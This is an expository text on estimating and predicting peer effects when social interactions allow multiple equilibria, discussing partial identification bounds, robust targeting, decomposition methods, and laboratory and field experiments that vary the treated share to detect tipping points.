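Researchers often need to assume a single equilibrium to estimate a model of peer influence, before they predict anything with it. Chen and Sasaki (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers*, study treatments that people or places partly choose, under the influence of their neighbours' choices. They use the logit model and assume that the peer coefficient lies between −4 and 4, which ensures a single equilibrium and lets them estimate the probability of each choice from its frequency in the data. They point out that with several equilibria, these probabilities could change abruptly as circumstances change, and their method of estimating effects would not work.

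They apply the method to 722 local labour markets in the United States that faced growing competition from Chinese imports. They find that this competition reduced manufacturing employment, and more so in areas with an exposed neighbour. They assume that the peer coefficient is within the limit, and their simulations use a value of 1, well inside it. The limit may matter little here, because they find that neighbouring areas' choices offset one another, which corresponds to a negative peer coefficient. In a well-mixed population, a negative coefficient makes the response curve slope downwards, so it crosses the diagonal only once.

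In Kim's application, peer influence is positive and the estimate is just below the limit. The data come from Pascaline Dupas's experiment in Kenya, which offered households vouchers of randomly varying value for insecticide-treated bed nets. Kim counts households within 500 metres of one another as neighbours, which gives 538 households in four villages with about 16 neighbours each. The estimated peer coefficient for buying a net is 2.308, against a limit of 2.507 for normally distributed tastes. On average, a household's probability of buying rises by 6.6 percentage points when its neighbours' expected rate rises by 10, which corresponds to a social multiplier of about 3. At the estimated coefficient, the multiplier could be as high as 12.6 in a village where every household had a 50% chance of buying.

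Kim imposes the limit during estimation, so the estimate could not have exceeded it. The data are also not precise enough to show that the true value is below the limit. In Kim's simulations on the same network, with a true coefficient of 1.5, the standard error was 0.23, more than the gap between the estimate and the limit. The estimate could also be too large, because households that live close together may resemble one another in ways that Kim's variables for wealth and education miss.

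The policy predictions also rely on this assumption. Kim uses the fitted model to simulate subsidies for households below various levels of wealth, and predicts that at most 17 percent of households would buy another net a year later under any of these rules. Each prediction uses the one equilibrium that the limit guarantees. Kim calls policy evaluation with multiple equilibria an important problem for future work. Researchers can already check for multiple equilibria by estimating the model without the limit and counting the equilibria at the estimated parameters, as Bisin and colleagues did for smoking.

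## Predictions when the selected equilibrium is unknown

If the fitted model has more than one equilibrium, a researcher who does not want to guess the selection rule can still predict a range. Economists call a model incomplete when it does not single out one outcome for given circumstances, a problem the econometrician Elie Tamer examined in 2003. Kline and Tamer (2024) explain in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* that, with such a model, the researcher can say only that the outcome will come from some set, even if every parameter is known.

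Suppose q, the share of students who are treated followers, rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in the school with two stable smoking rates. Smoking is 20 or 60 percent before the change and 20 percent after it, so the effect is either zero or a fall of 40 percentage points. In a district with many such schools, the average effect can lie anywhere between these values, depending on how many schools began at the high equilibrium. A survey of smoking before the change would remove the uncertainty, because only one equilibrium remains afterwards.

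The range of possible effects is wider for an expansion that stops short of the fold. If q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the smoking rate is 20 or 80 percent before the expansion and 20 or 60 percent after it. All four combinations are consistent with the students' scores, so the effect lies between a fall of 60 percentage points and a rise of 40. Smoking would rise if the school moved from its low equilibrium to the high one as the programme expanded. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the selection rule.

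### Estimation and prediction

According to *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026), the choices in the data can uniquely determine the parameters for tastes and peer influence, even when those parameters allow several equilibria. The argument uses the condition that every equilibrium must satisfy and does not require solving for the equilibria.

For example, take two large schools with no course and the logit scores α = −3 and γ = 6, one with 7.07 percent of students smoking and the other with 92.93 percent. At an equilibrium, the log odds of smoking equal α + γm, where m is the smoking rate. The log odds are −2.576 in the first school and 2.576 in the second. Dividing the difference of 5.15 by the gap of 0.859 between the smoking rates gives γ = 6. The calculation works because the schools have the same tastes but are at different equilibria. It does not predict which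 of the two rates a third school will settle at.

Parameter estimates are also uncertain, and a small error can change the equilibrium set. When 49 percent of students are treated followers, the high equilibrium exists if the followers' taste for smoking is −0.5 but not if it is −0.52. Kline and Tamer therefore base their predictions on the whole range of plausible parameter values and allow for tastes that the researcher cannot observe. The result is a probability distribution over sets of outcomes. Suppose a planner expects 30 of a district's 100 schools to be past their fold after an expansion and cannot tell which equilibrium the others will reach. Smoking must then be low in 30 schools and could be low in all 100, so the chance that a randomly chosen school has low smoking is between 30 and 100 percent.

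### Bounds from monotone responses

Some predictions do not require estimates of how people influence one another. Manski (2013), in *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, starts from potential outcomes that may depend on the whole assignment of treatments. The researcher then assumes that certain assignments give a person the same outcome, for example all assignments that treat the same members of that person's group.

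Without some limit of this kind, even an experiment may be uninformative. In a working paper of the same title, Manski (2010) noted that random assignment generally does not help if some people are leaders who may affect outcomes throughout the population, as patient zero does.

Within separate groups, an assumption about the direction of the response can narrow the range. Suppose a district wants to know what share of its students would smoke if every school had q = 0.4. In one third of its schools q is 0.2 and 80 percent smoke, in another third q is 0.4 and 60 percent smoke, and in the rest q is 0.6 and 20 percent smoke. Only the middle third shows the smoking rate at q = 0.4. If the rate in the other schools could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the district average would lie between 20 and 87 percent.

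If a larger programme never raises smoking, then at q = 0.4 at most 80 percent of students in the first third of schools would smoke, and at least 20 percent in the last third, which narrows the average to between 27 and 80 percent. If the district also gave larger programmes to schools whose students were more inclined to smoke, then at the same q the first third would smoke no more than the middle third and the last third no less, so the average would be between 40 and 73 percent. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes Manski's results as a generalisation of earlier bounds of this kind, which assumed that people do not affect one another.

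Manski places such assumptions directly on the outcomes. Lazzati (2015), in *Treatment response with social interactions*, instead makes assumptions about how each person responds to the treatment and to other people. If people reinforce one another, the lowest and highest equilibria move in the direction the treatment pushes, as in the theorem of Milgrom and Roberts.

Because a group could still switch between equilibria, Lazzati also assumes that each group is always at its lowest or highest equilibrium and never switches against the direction of the treatment. The assumption is unnecessary if the treatment is so strong that every new equilibrium lies beyond every old one. In the school, the assumption excludes the 40-point rise but still allows a 60-point fall. Comparing different groups requires the stronger condition that they are all at their lowest equilibrium or all at their highest.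 Romero's laboratory groups, which settled on different levels of effort at the same cost, would violate this condition.

Lazzati applied the method to police and crime in 314 cities in New York state in 2009, excluding New York City. Crime may be mutually reinforcing because police with more offenders to pursue are less likely to catch any one of them. The table gives bounds on the percentage of people who would commit a crime if every city had the same number of officers. Lazzati assumes that each person commits at most one crime a year, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

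| Officers per 1,000 residents | Crime reinforces crime | Also, more police never raise crime | Or instead, crime-prone cities hire more police |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–96.7% | 2.9–89.3% | 1.8–89.3% |
| 2 | 0.1–95.0% | 2.2–54.9% | 1.4–55.0% |
| 3 | 0.5–89.7% | 1.2–18.4% | 1.3–20.0% |
| 4 | 0–99.8% | 0.02–4.1% | 0.01–1.5% |

The steep fall in the upper bounds in the last two columns is not evidence that police deter crime. Just over half of the people in the data live in cities with more than two officers per 1,000 residents. The data don't limit how many of them would commit crimes if there were only two, so the upper bound counts them all as committing crimes. Few people live in cities with more than four officers per 1,000 residents, so the bound at four is tight. If no more than a quarter of people would ever commit a crime, the upper bound at two officers drops from 55 to 14 percent.

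Wide bounds can still be enough to decide a policy question. Lazzati puts the cost of an officer at $105,000 and the average harm from a crime at $400. One more officer per 1,000 people then costs $105 per resident. Going from three officers to four prevents at most 22 crimes per 100 residents, worth $87 per resident, so the benefit is less than the cost. Going from two to three might be worth the cost. The conclusion about a fourth officer would no longer follow if the average harm from a crime were more than about $483. The two assumptions about police also cannot be tested with the data, because one implies less crime in cities with more police and the other implies more.

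### Planning for the worst equilibrium

A planner who cannot narrow the bounds may prefer the policy with the best worst case. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, applies this maximin rule to choosing whom to treat in a network when treatment places are limited. Wang makes no assumption about selection, arguing that researchers cannot test the usual ones. In the school of 100, the worst case is the highest smoking rate. Giving 50 places to followers guarantees that only 20 percent smoke, while 49 places guarantee no better than 51 percent.

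A large network can have too many equilibria to list. Wang shows that listing them is unnecessary if people reinforce one another, because one equilibrium then gives everyone their minimum probability of acting. A computer can find it by starting with nobody acting and letting people respond to one another until nothing changes. This shortcut fails when people discourage one another. In the vaccination example, either person might be the one who goes unvaccinated, so each has a minimum of zero. But one of them is vaccinated in either equilibrium, so adding the two minimums understates the number of people vaccinated.

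The planner must then compare assignments, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 30 households out of 200. Wang's algorithm selects the household whose treatment raises the lowest equilibrium most, recalculates, and selects the next household in the same way until every place is filled.

An algorithm that chooses households one at a time can perform poorly when households reinforce each other's decisions. Suppose a village has a cluster of ten households, each of which joins a scheme if it is treated or if at least two others in the cluster have joined. The other households live in pairs, and treating one member of a pair brings in both. If only two households can be treated, the algorithm treats one in each of two pairs and four households join, whereas treating two in the cluster would have brought in all ten. Wang proves that the algorithm always achieves some fraction of the best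 possible worst case, but the fraction depends on the network and the parameters.

Wang tested the method on data from 43 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, where a microfinance organisation had invited teachers, shopkeepers and other influential people to meetings about its loans. Wang fitted the model to each village separately and found that households reinforced one another's decisions in 16 of them. For these 16, Wang chose new households to invite, keeping the number of invitations the same. The predicted share of households taking loans at the lowest equilibrium rose by 20 to 270 percent, and by 116 percent on average. In one village it rose from 25 to 41 percent, and in another from 4 to 13 percent.

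Most of this gain comes from inviting different households, and little of it can come from avoiding a bad equilibrium. Under the original invitations, only four of the 16 villages had more than one equilibrium, and in each of those the highest and lowest equilibrium take-up differed by at most six points.

The gains are also differences between two predictions of a fitted model, and Wang treats the estimated parameters as the true ones. The organisation invited only 10 to 51 households per village and chose prominent ones, so the data give little evidence of how other households would have responded. An algorithm that looks for the largest estimated effects will also tend to pick households whose effects the model overstates. The model reproduces actual take-up well in 15 of the villages, but in the other it predicts take-up of 48 percent when 19 percent of households had taken a loan. The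 predicted gain of 37 percent in that village is calculated from the incorrect 48 percent.

### Past patterns as predictions

With data on many groups, a researcher may be able to predict a policy's effect from groups that already live under similar conditions. For example, one could predict smoking at q = 0.6 by averaging the smoking rates of schools already at 0.6. Labour economists use such decomposition methods to estimate, for instance, how a higher minimum wage would change wage inequality. The methods are harder to justify when people respond to one another, because a new policy may give them reasons to change their behaviour.

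Canen and Song (2026) show in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* when the simple average agrees with the equilibrium prediction. The policy may change only conditions that everyone involved can observe, and in the basic version those conditions must be unrelated to what the researcher cannot observe. The selection rule must also stay the same wherever the equilibrium set does. If 70 percent of schools now at q = 0.4 are at their high equilibrium, a school that the policy moves to 0.4 must have a 70 percent chance of ending up there. The condition on the selection rule holds automatically when there is only one equilibrium.

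These conditions don't require smooth responses. If the data include schools on both sides of the fold, the averages already include the jump. But the condition on selection fails if groups stay close to their previous behaviour. Schools that expanded their programmes to 0.4 may then have 60 percent smoking, while schools that cut back from 0.6 to 0.4 may still have 20 percent. Canen and Song consider the selection condition reasonable for small policy changes, though not harmless.

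The approach needs many groups because each group shows only one equilibrium. The groups also need to be independent, since a hundred schools that copied one another might be hardly more informative than one. If 70 of 100 independent schools at q = 0.4 have 60 percent smoking and the other 30 have 20 percent, the average of 48 percent reflects how often each equilibrium occurs. The researcher does not need to know the students' scores.

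Canen and Song replace the prediction with bounds when a policy moves schools beyond the observed range. Suppose the values of q in a district run evenly from 0 to 0.4, all schools are at their highest equilibrium, and a policy raises every q by 0.1. A quarter of the schools end up above 0.4, where there are no data, so their smoking rates could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The district's average therefore lies between 56 and 81 percent, and the true value is 70. If the policy raises q by 0.2, half the schools leave the range and the bounds widen to 35 and 85 percent. The true value is now 54 percent because a quarter of the schools have passed the fold, whereas extending the straight line would give 60. The bounds remain valid when schools pass the fold because they assume nothing about the schools outside the range.

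Canen and Song also simulated two firms deciding whether to enter a market, where the rule for choosing between equilibria changed after the policy. The true entry rate could then fall outside the bounds, especially after small policy changes, when the bounds are narrow. The error stayed below three percentage points if the rule changed only a little and few markets had two equilibria. The error could be much larger when people conform. If schools at q = 0.4 went from being equally likely to be in either equilibrium to always being in the higher one, average smoking would rise from 40 to 60 percent.

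Canen and Song tested their method on the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a US law that had restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport since 1979. The full repeal took effect in 2014. They used data from before the repeal to predict how often four airlines would enter the 81 affected markets, then compared the predictions with actual entry in 2015. Ciliberto and Tamer had earlier estimated an entry model without assuming a selection rule, and had reported the largest increase in entry it allowed. The table shows the change in the share of these markets that each airline served, in percentage points.

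| Airline | Linear prediction | Flexible prediction | Ciliberto and Tamer's maximum | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | +51 | +45 | +47 | +47 |
| United | −1 | +4 | +15 | 0 |
| American | −3 | +13 | +46 | −4 |
| Delta | −2 | +17 | +50 | +46 |

Both versions came close for Southwest and United. For American, only the linear version came close, although the flexible one follows the theory more closely. Both missed Delta's expansion. Canen and Song suggest possible reasons for the miss, such as Delta's merger with Northwest Airlines and the counting of connecting flights as separate markets. A change in the selection rule could produce the same kind of error.

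Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about peer influence, because airlines deter one another from entering a market. When there are two equilibria, they often differ in which airline enters but hardly in how many do. When people conform to one another, the equilibria differ in how many people act, so switching from one equilibrium to the other changes the total far more.

### Spillovers through a shared state

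Many experiments cover only one connected population, so there are no other groups to average over. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (Park and Yang, 2026) studies populations in which treatment spreads locally, through a network, and globally, through something everyone shares, such as prices, wages or the prevalence of a disease. It extends the theorem of Hu and colleagues to show that in large populations, the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment is the sum of a direct effect, a local spillover and a global spillover. A researcher can correctly estimate the local spillover while modeling only the network, or the global spillover while modeling only the shared state.

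In the well-mixed recycling town with 10 percent of households treated, the direct effect is 0.93 and the full marginal effect is 3.7. The remaining 2.8 is global spillover, since no household has closer ties to some neighbours than to others. A researcher who compared households with many and few treated neighbours would correctly find no local spillover but miss three quarters of the effect.

To measure the global part, the researcher needs variation in the shared state or in how individuals experience it. Park and Yang suggest adding another layer of randomisation to the experiment or using an instrument, an outside influence that affects outcomes only by shifting the shared state. For example, researchers studying a cash-transfer programme that raises food prices could give small discounts to randomly chosen households to measure how buyers respond to prices. They could then combine that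 response with the price rise that the programme causes.

A small shift in the shared state would still not reveal a second stable equilibrium. To find the one in the recycling town, someone would have to temporarily raise the share of households that recycle from 17 percent to above the unstable level of 33 percent.

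## Laboratory and field experiments that vary the treated share

In a small online group, an experimenter can add people who act on instructions, vary their number, and repeat the experiment with another group. Few researchers could do this in a town, for example by getting a third of residents to start recycling for a month to see whether the rest follow.

### Committed minorities in a naming game

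Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people for *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) and assigned them at random to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both partners typed a name for it. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). Players saw only their partner's answer, so a name could spread only through these pairings.

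Each group soon settled on one name. Confederates working for the experimenters then all began typing a different name and continued until the end. Like the treated households in the recycling town, they acted the same way whatever the others did, so the treated share is the confederates' share of the group.

In five groups, confederates made up at most 21 percent of the players. A few of the other players tried the new name but went back to the old one, and on average only 6 percent of non-confederates were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and 72 to 100 percent of the other players adopted the new name. Centola and colleagues ran the groups in pairs of equal size, with the confederate share below 25 percent in one group and at or above it in the other. In one pair, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate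 than the group that did not.

If the size of the minority had no effect, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that the five groups that changed were the five with the largest minorities. The outcomes also look more like a jump than a steep slope, because no group finished near the middle. No minority was between 21 and 25 percent, so the experiment doesn't show where in that range the change occurs. It could hardly have been more precise, because one person makes up 3 to 5 percent of a group of 20 to 30.

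The comparison of two groups that differed by one confederate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a second run of the same groups might have ended differently. When Centola and colleagues simulated groups of 24 over 45 rounds, the average length of a trial, they could not predict the outcome with certainty for minorities between about 20 and 30 percent.

### Memory and the critical share

In the model that Centola and colleagues used, each player remembers the last M names that partners typed and types the most common one. With M = 12, the model correctly predicted about 80 percent of players' choices. In *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, Wyse and Foxall (2024) worked out what this rule implies for a very large group.

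Suppose that a share r of all the names people use is the new one. Each of a player's M memories is then the new name with probability r, and Φ(r) is the probability that the player uses the new name, with ties decided by a coin toss. If a share s of the group is committed to the new name, an equilibrium satisfies

r = s + (1 − s)Φ(r).

This is the equation for the recycling town, with Φ in place of F. When M is 4, Φ(r) is 3r² − 2r³, the same as the town's curve, so the fold is again at a treated share of one ninth. When M is 12, the fold is at 24.2 percent, and Centola and colleagues found the same share when they simulated groups of 1,000 or more. Just below that share, about 10 percent of the uncommitted players use the new name, and just above it all of them eventually do.

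The critical share of about 25 percent depends on this game and these players' memories, as Centola and colleagues stress. In their simulations, the critical share was 40 percent when players remembered 100 names, and below 10 percent when the new name paid twice as much as the old one. If players only repeat the last name they heard, any committed minority, however small, will eventually convert the whole group. The confederates also stayed until the end of every trial, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would have lasted without them.

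### Abandoning a costly norm

Real groups often have to change without confederates. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, called societies. In each period, the members of a society met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. In each later period, each person had some chance of switching permanently to earning more from green. If this switch in earnings counts as treatment, the treated share rose gradually from zero to 100 percent within every society.

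Players whose colours did not match paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people choosing the other colour. Let q be the share of people choosing green, b the extra earnings from choosing green, and c the largest possible penalty. If the penalty grows in proportion to the share choosing the other colour, a person who chooses green expects to lose c(1 − q)² and a person who chooses blue expects to lose cq². Green then pays better when b is greater than c(1 − 2q), which means that q must be above

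½ − b/(2c).

Andreoni and colleagues call this value the tipping threshold. For example, it is 30 percent when b is 40 percent of c. It is the threshold of someone who thinks their own choice will not influence anyone else. People who expect to speed up the change by going early have lower thresholds.

Each condition had six societies, with 20 people in each except for the small ones, which had 10.

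| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| High benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Small societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the first to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
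| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

None of the six societies in the baseline condition moved to green, although everyone would eventually have earned more if all had switched. A researcher who observed only these societies would conclude that changing people's preferences has no effect on the norm, even when the change reaches the whole population. With the poll, five of six societies switched, although the payoffs were the same. The same payoffs can therefore support either colour, and people's expectations of one another influence which one occurs. This is some of the clearest experimental evidence that a group can have several equilibria and that an intervention can alter the selection rule.

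The reward for changing first went to the four people who had chosen the winning colour for longest. In every society a group started choosing green early, but half of the societies failed to follow. Andreoni and colleagues think that the reward motivated the earliest movers but not people who were slightly less willing, much as Granovetter's riot stops when nobody has the next threshold.

A threshold model with two fitted parameters correctly predicted whether change would occur in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. It also predicted well when Andreoni and colleagues fitted it to half of their conditions and applied it to the rest, and it matched the outcome of all ten of Centola's groups. These results show that people in such games behave roughly as threshold models predict, but not that real norms have the same payoffs, because the experimenters chose payoffs that make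 several equilibria possible. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* describes a game that goes further, with a rule that changes the group's norm when enough players choose the alternative.

The experiment also varied the incentives and information that everyone faced, and the treated share changed only with time. Apart from the societies that set their own penalties, no society had a tipping threshold between 30 and 43 percent. In the model, the change comes at about 35 percent, but the data show only that it lies somewhere in that range.

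### Parallel histories

The baseline societies all ended the same way, but groups that start out identical can also reach different outcomes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and the bands. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every world.

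The same songs reached different market shares in different worlds. To check that this was more than chance, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the visitors who saw no download counts into two random halves and compared the songs' market shares in each. The differences between worlds were larger than those between halves. They were larger still in another experiment, where the page made other people's choices more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by their success among the independent visitors, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

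Running eight worlds was informative because anyone who saw only one would have taken its hits for the best songs. But the experiment did not vary a treated share, and its results are not evidence of separate stable equilibria. Each visitor came once and could not reconsider, so early downloads stayed in the count whatever later visitors did. A song could therefore finish anywhere in a wide range, whereas a school with two stable smoking rates would settle near one or the other.

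### Saturation experiments

Outside the laboratory, researchers can use villages, schools or neighbourhoods as separate populations. A saturation experiment has two lotteries. In an experiment with 60 villages, the first lottery might set the treated share at zero in 20 villages, 30 percent in another 20 and 60 percent in the rest. The second picks which households to treat in the last two groups. Villages with different shares otherwise differ only by chance, so their average outcomes show how a whole village behaves at each share, which an experiment in one connected population cannot reveal.

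Hudgens and Halloran showed in 2008 that the two lotteries identify both treatment and spillover effects if people influence one another only within their own group, a condition called partial interference. The design suits vaccine trials because, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains, researchers can randomise both communities and the individuals within them.

*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a job training programme that creates no jobs, so trainees get work at other people's expense. Suppose half the people in some towns receive the training, and 60 percent of them find work, compared with 40 percent of their untrained neighbours and 50 percent of people in towns without a programme. The direct effect is 20 points, the spillover effect on untrained people is −10 points, and average employment is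 unchanged. An experiment in one town would measure only the direct effect. Treatment for intestinal worms can have the opposite pattern, since treated people soon catch worms again from their neighbours. The direct effect is then close to zero at every treated share, even though treating nearly everyone reduces infection.

These experiments have to divide a limited number of groups among the treated shares. Baird and colleagues show that if outcomes change linearly with the treated share, the best design for estimating the slope uses only two shares, equally far from 50 percent and at least 71 percentage points apart. The two shares are about 15 and 85 percent when people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups. However, a jump anywhere between the two shares could produce the same estimate as a straight line. Testing for a curve takes at least three shares, and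 locating a jump takes many more.

Their calculations also assume that the variance of outcomes is the same at every treated share. This is wrong near a fold, where some groups will have jumped and others will not, so an experiment will be less precise there than planned. Interviewing more people in each village will hardly help. If everyone in a village changes together, a second person's answer adds almost nothing to the first, so greater precision requires more villages.

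The assigned share can also be very different from the treated share of the whole population. Baird and colleagues mention an experiment that sampled every fourth household in each neighbourhood and offered treatment to 80 percent of the sample, or 20 percent of all households. In another, only 3 percent of all neighbourhoods were eligible, so treating every eligible neighbourhood would raise the treated share from zero to 3 percent and could not reach any fold above that share.

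### Health education in Honduran villages

Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, tested an unusually wide range of shares. They enrolled 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages in western Honduras and offered chosen households 22 months of home visits about the health of mothers and young children. They chose 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100 percent of households, with 22 villages at each share. At each intermediate share, they picked households at random in 11 villages. In the other 11, they picked random households and then treated a randomly chosen friend of each, because a person's friends have, on average, more friends than that person does.

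Two years after the start, the researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among all participants, visited or not. The visits clearly changed 33 of these among the people who received them, and spillovers were documented for 18. Outcomes improved more at higher treated shares, especially for practices, which were harder to change than knowledge. Ten of the 44 practices showed significant spillovers from people at least two steps away in the network. Choosing friends to receive the visits was more effective than choosing people at random, mainly at low treated shares.

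Airoldi and Christakis report that the effects have a threshold that differs by outcome. In the drawing that illustrates their theory, adoption follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply after a critical share. They measured the threshold, however, by estimating the share of treated households at which adoption became statistically indistinguishable from adoption in villages where everyone was treated. For the belief that fathers should attend prenatal care, this share was 39 percent when households were chosen at random and 32 percent when friends were chosen.

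An experiment can find a low threshold of this kind even if the response has no jump or S-shaped curve. About 69 percent of people in villages with no treated households knew that zinc helps to treat diarrhoea, compared with 76 percent where all households were treated, a difference of 6.9 points. If the response were a straight line, villages with 32 percent of households treated would be about 5 points below fully treated villages. If the standard deviation between villages were 8 points, a comparison of 11 such villages with the 22 fully treated ones would fail to detect this shortfall nearly two times in three, and the researchers would conclude that treating 32 percent was enough.

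The trial is therefore good evidence that health advice spreads within villages and that its effects grow with the treated share, but it is not evidence for a fold. The trial could also have missed a fold, because the higher shares were 20 and 25 points apart. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, which analyses data from Honduras, assumes that a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and on the share of treated households in the village. This assumption would fail if a village could settle at either of two equilibria at the same share.

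### Latrines, planting pits and coupons

Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak (2015), in *Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world*, report a trial in 380 communities in rural Bangladesh. In some communities, poor, landless households received subsidies for hygienic latrines by lottery, and the share of winners varied between communities. Where most of the landless poor received a subsidy, latrine ownership rose by 22 percentage points among the winners and by 8.5 points among their unsubsidised neighbours. A campaign of information and encouragement alone had no detectable effect. The spillover suggests mutual reinforcement, which a fold requires. But the reported gains are averages over many communities, and the subsidised households were a share of the eligible poor, not of all households.

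Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, trained two farmers in each of 200 villages in Malawi in pit planting, a technique for conserving water and soil, and varied which farmers they trained. The pattern of adoption suggested that most farmers needed to learn about the technique from more than one person before they tried it. Because every village had two trained farmers, the experiment could not show what a larger treated share would do. It does show that some farmers have thresholds above one acquaintance, so the technique can spread from two trained farmers who know the same people when it would not spread from two who don't.

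Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, tested this more directly in a countrywide marketing experiment. A coupon offered a mobile data product, and a lottery decided whether one friend of a given person or two received encouragement to pass it on. The signals from two friends reinforced each other. If a second friend adds more than the first did, the response curve gets steeper after its start, as on the lower half of an S-shaped curve. This steepening is necessary for a fold when everyone begins without the product, but not sufficient. The experiment also compared individuals within one country at a single overall treated share.

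### How a smooth average can hide jumps

Most field experiments report averages over villages. Suppose that 10 percent of people in every village use a hygienic latrine until the village's treated share reaches a critical value, when use jumps to 60 percent. The critical value differs between villages and is spread evenly from 20 to 80 percent. A researcher runs a saturation experiment with 12 villages at each treated share, and the critical values in each group of 12 happen to follow the even spread exactly.

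| Treated share | Villages at 10% use | Villages at 60% use | Average use | Median village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10 | 2 | 18% | 10% |
| 40% | 8 | 4 | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 4 | 8 | 43% | 60% |
| 70% | 2 | 10 | 52% | 60% |
| 80% | 0 | 12 | 60% | 60% |

Average use rises linearly, by 8.3 points for every 10-point increase in the treated share, although use does not rise this way in any single village. In a second district, use might rise smoothly at that rate in every village. The two districts would have the same average use at every treated share from 20 to 80 percent, so no test based on the averages could distinguish them.

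A government planning a programme for the whole district may care only about the average, and it can safely extrapolate the line between 20 and 80 percent. The line is a poor guide to what will happen in a single village. Raising the treated share from 50 to 52 percent adds 1.7 points on average because one village in 30 gains 50 points and the others gain nothing.

The full marginal effect, averaged across the district, is also the same at every share in this range, so it never shows the growing response that can warn of a fold in a single town. This limits what can be learned from a design that Viviano and Rudder (2023), in *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference*, propose for a small number of large populations. They vary the treatment probability between paired clusters to estimate the marginal effect without assuming anything about who influences whom. The design measures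 a slope at the shares it compares, and a moderate slope could come from every village moving a little or from a few villages jumping.

Medians can show jumps more clearly than averages. In the example, the median village stays at 10 percent up to a treated share of 40 percent and is at 60 percent once the share reaches 60 percent. Airoldi and Christakis plot medians of 11 villages, but with tested shares of 30, 50 and 75 percent, a step like this would look the same as a steep rise. The median also rises smoothly when the jumps are small compared with the ordinary differences between villages.

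### Evidence that could reveal a jump

The most direct check is to plot use in every village at a single treated share and see whether the distribution has one peak or two. At 50 percent treated, both districts average 35 percent use, but half the villages in the first are at 10 percent and half are at 60, while every village in the second is at 35. Airoldi and Christakis's *Village-level data for the Honduras 176 RCT* (2024) makes this kind of check possible for their trial.

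If half of the villages are at each of two levels and outcomes are normally distributed around each level, the combined distribution has two peaks only when the jump between the levels is more than twice the standard deviation. The largest difference that Airoldi and Christakis mention in their comparison of outcomes in Honduras was in knowledge about exclusive breastfeeding, which was 21 points higher in fully treated villages than in untreated ones. Even if this whole difference were a jump, the villages would form two peaks only if their standard deviation around each level were below about 10 points. With 11 villages, the jump would have to be larger still for the pattern to be convincing.

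Lasting differences between villages can also produce two peaks. If half of the villages respond strongly to treatment and half hardly at all, their outcomes will separate even if each village changes smoothly. Comparing outcomes at several treated shares distinguishes this case from jumps. With smooth responses, the two peaks start together and move apart as the treated share rises, whereas with jumps, the peaks stay roughly where they are and villages move from one to the other.

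Researchers can also place several groups on each side of a suspected critical share. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) describes a way to compare two neighbouring shares without assuming how outcomes are distributed. The researcher samples some untreated people in each village, fixing their number beforehand so that it does not depend on the share the village received. The researcher then reshuffles the two share labels among the villages and counts how often the reshuffled gap in outcomes is at least as large as the real one. With two villages at each share there are only six ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect separation could arise by chance one time in six. With four at each share there are 70 ways.

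A significant gap would still not distinguish a jump from a steep slope, since both produce a large difference over a short distance. Intermediate outcomes are more informative. If use rises smoothly from 10 to 60 percent as the treated share goes from 45 to 55 percent, villages with a 50 percent share should have use near 35 percent. If use jumps, hardly any villages should be near 35 percent, whichever side of the jump they are on. Group size limits how close the compared shares can be. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) requires every share in the design to correspond to a different number of treated people, so in a village of 20 households the shares must be at least 5 percentage points apart.

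When critical shares differ as much as in the example, no single share is critical for most villages. Researchers should then raise the treated share in steps within each village, as happened with preferences in Andreoni's societies, and watch for a sudden change. They need to wait long enough at each step, because a group just past a fold can take many rounds to move. Some villages should stay at their original share, to rule out an outside event as the cause of the change.

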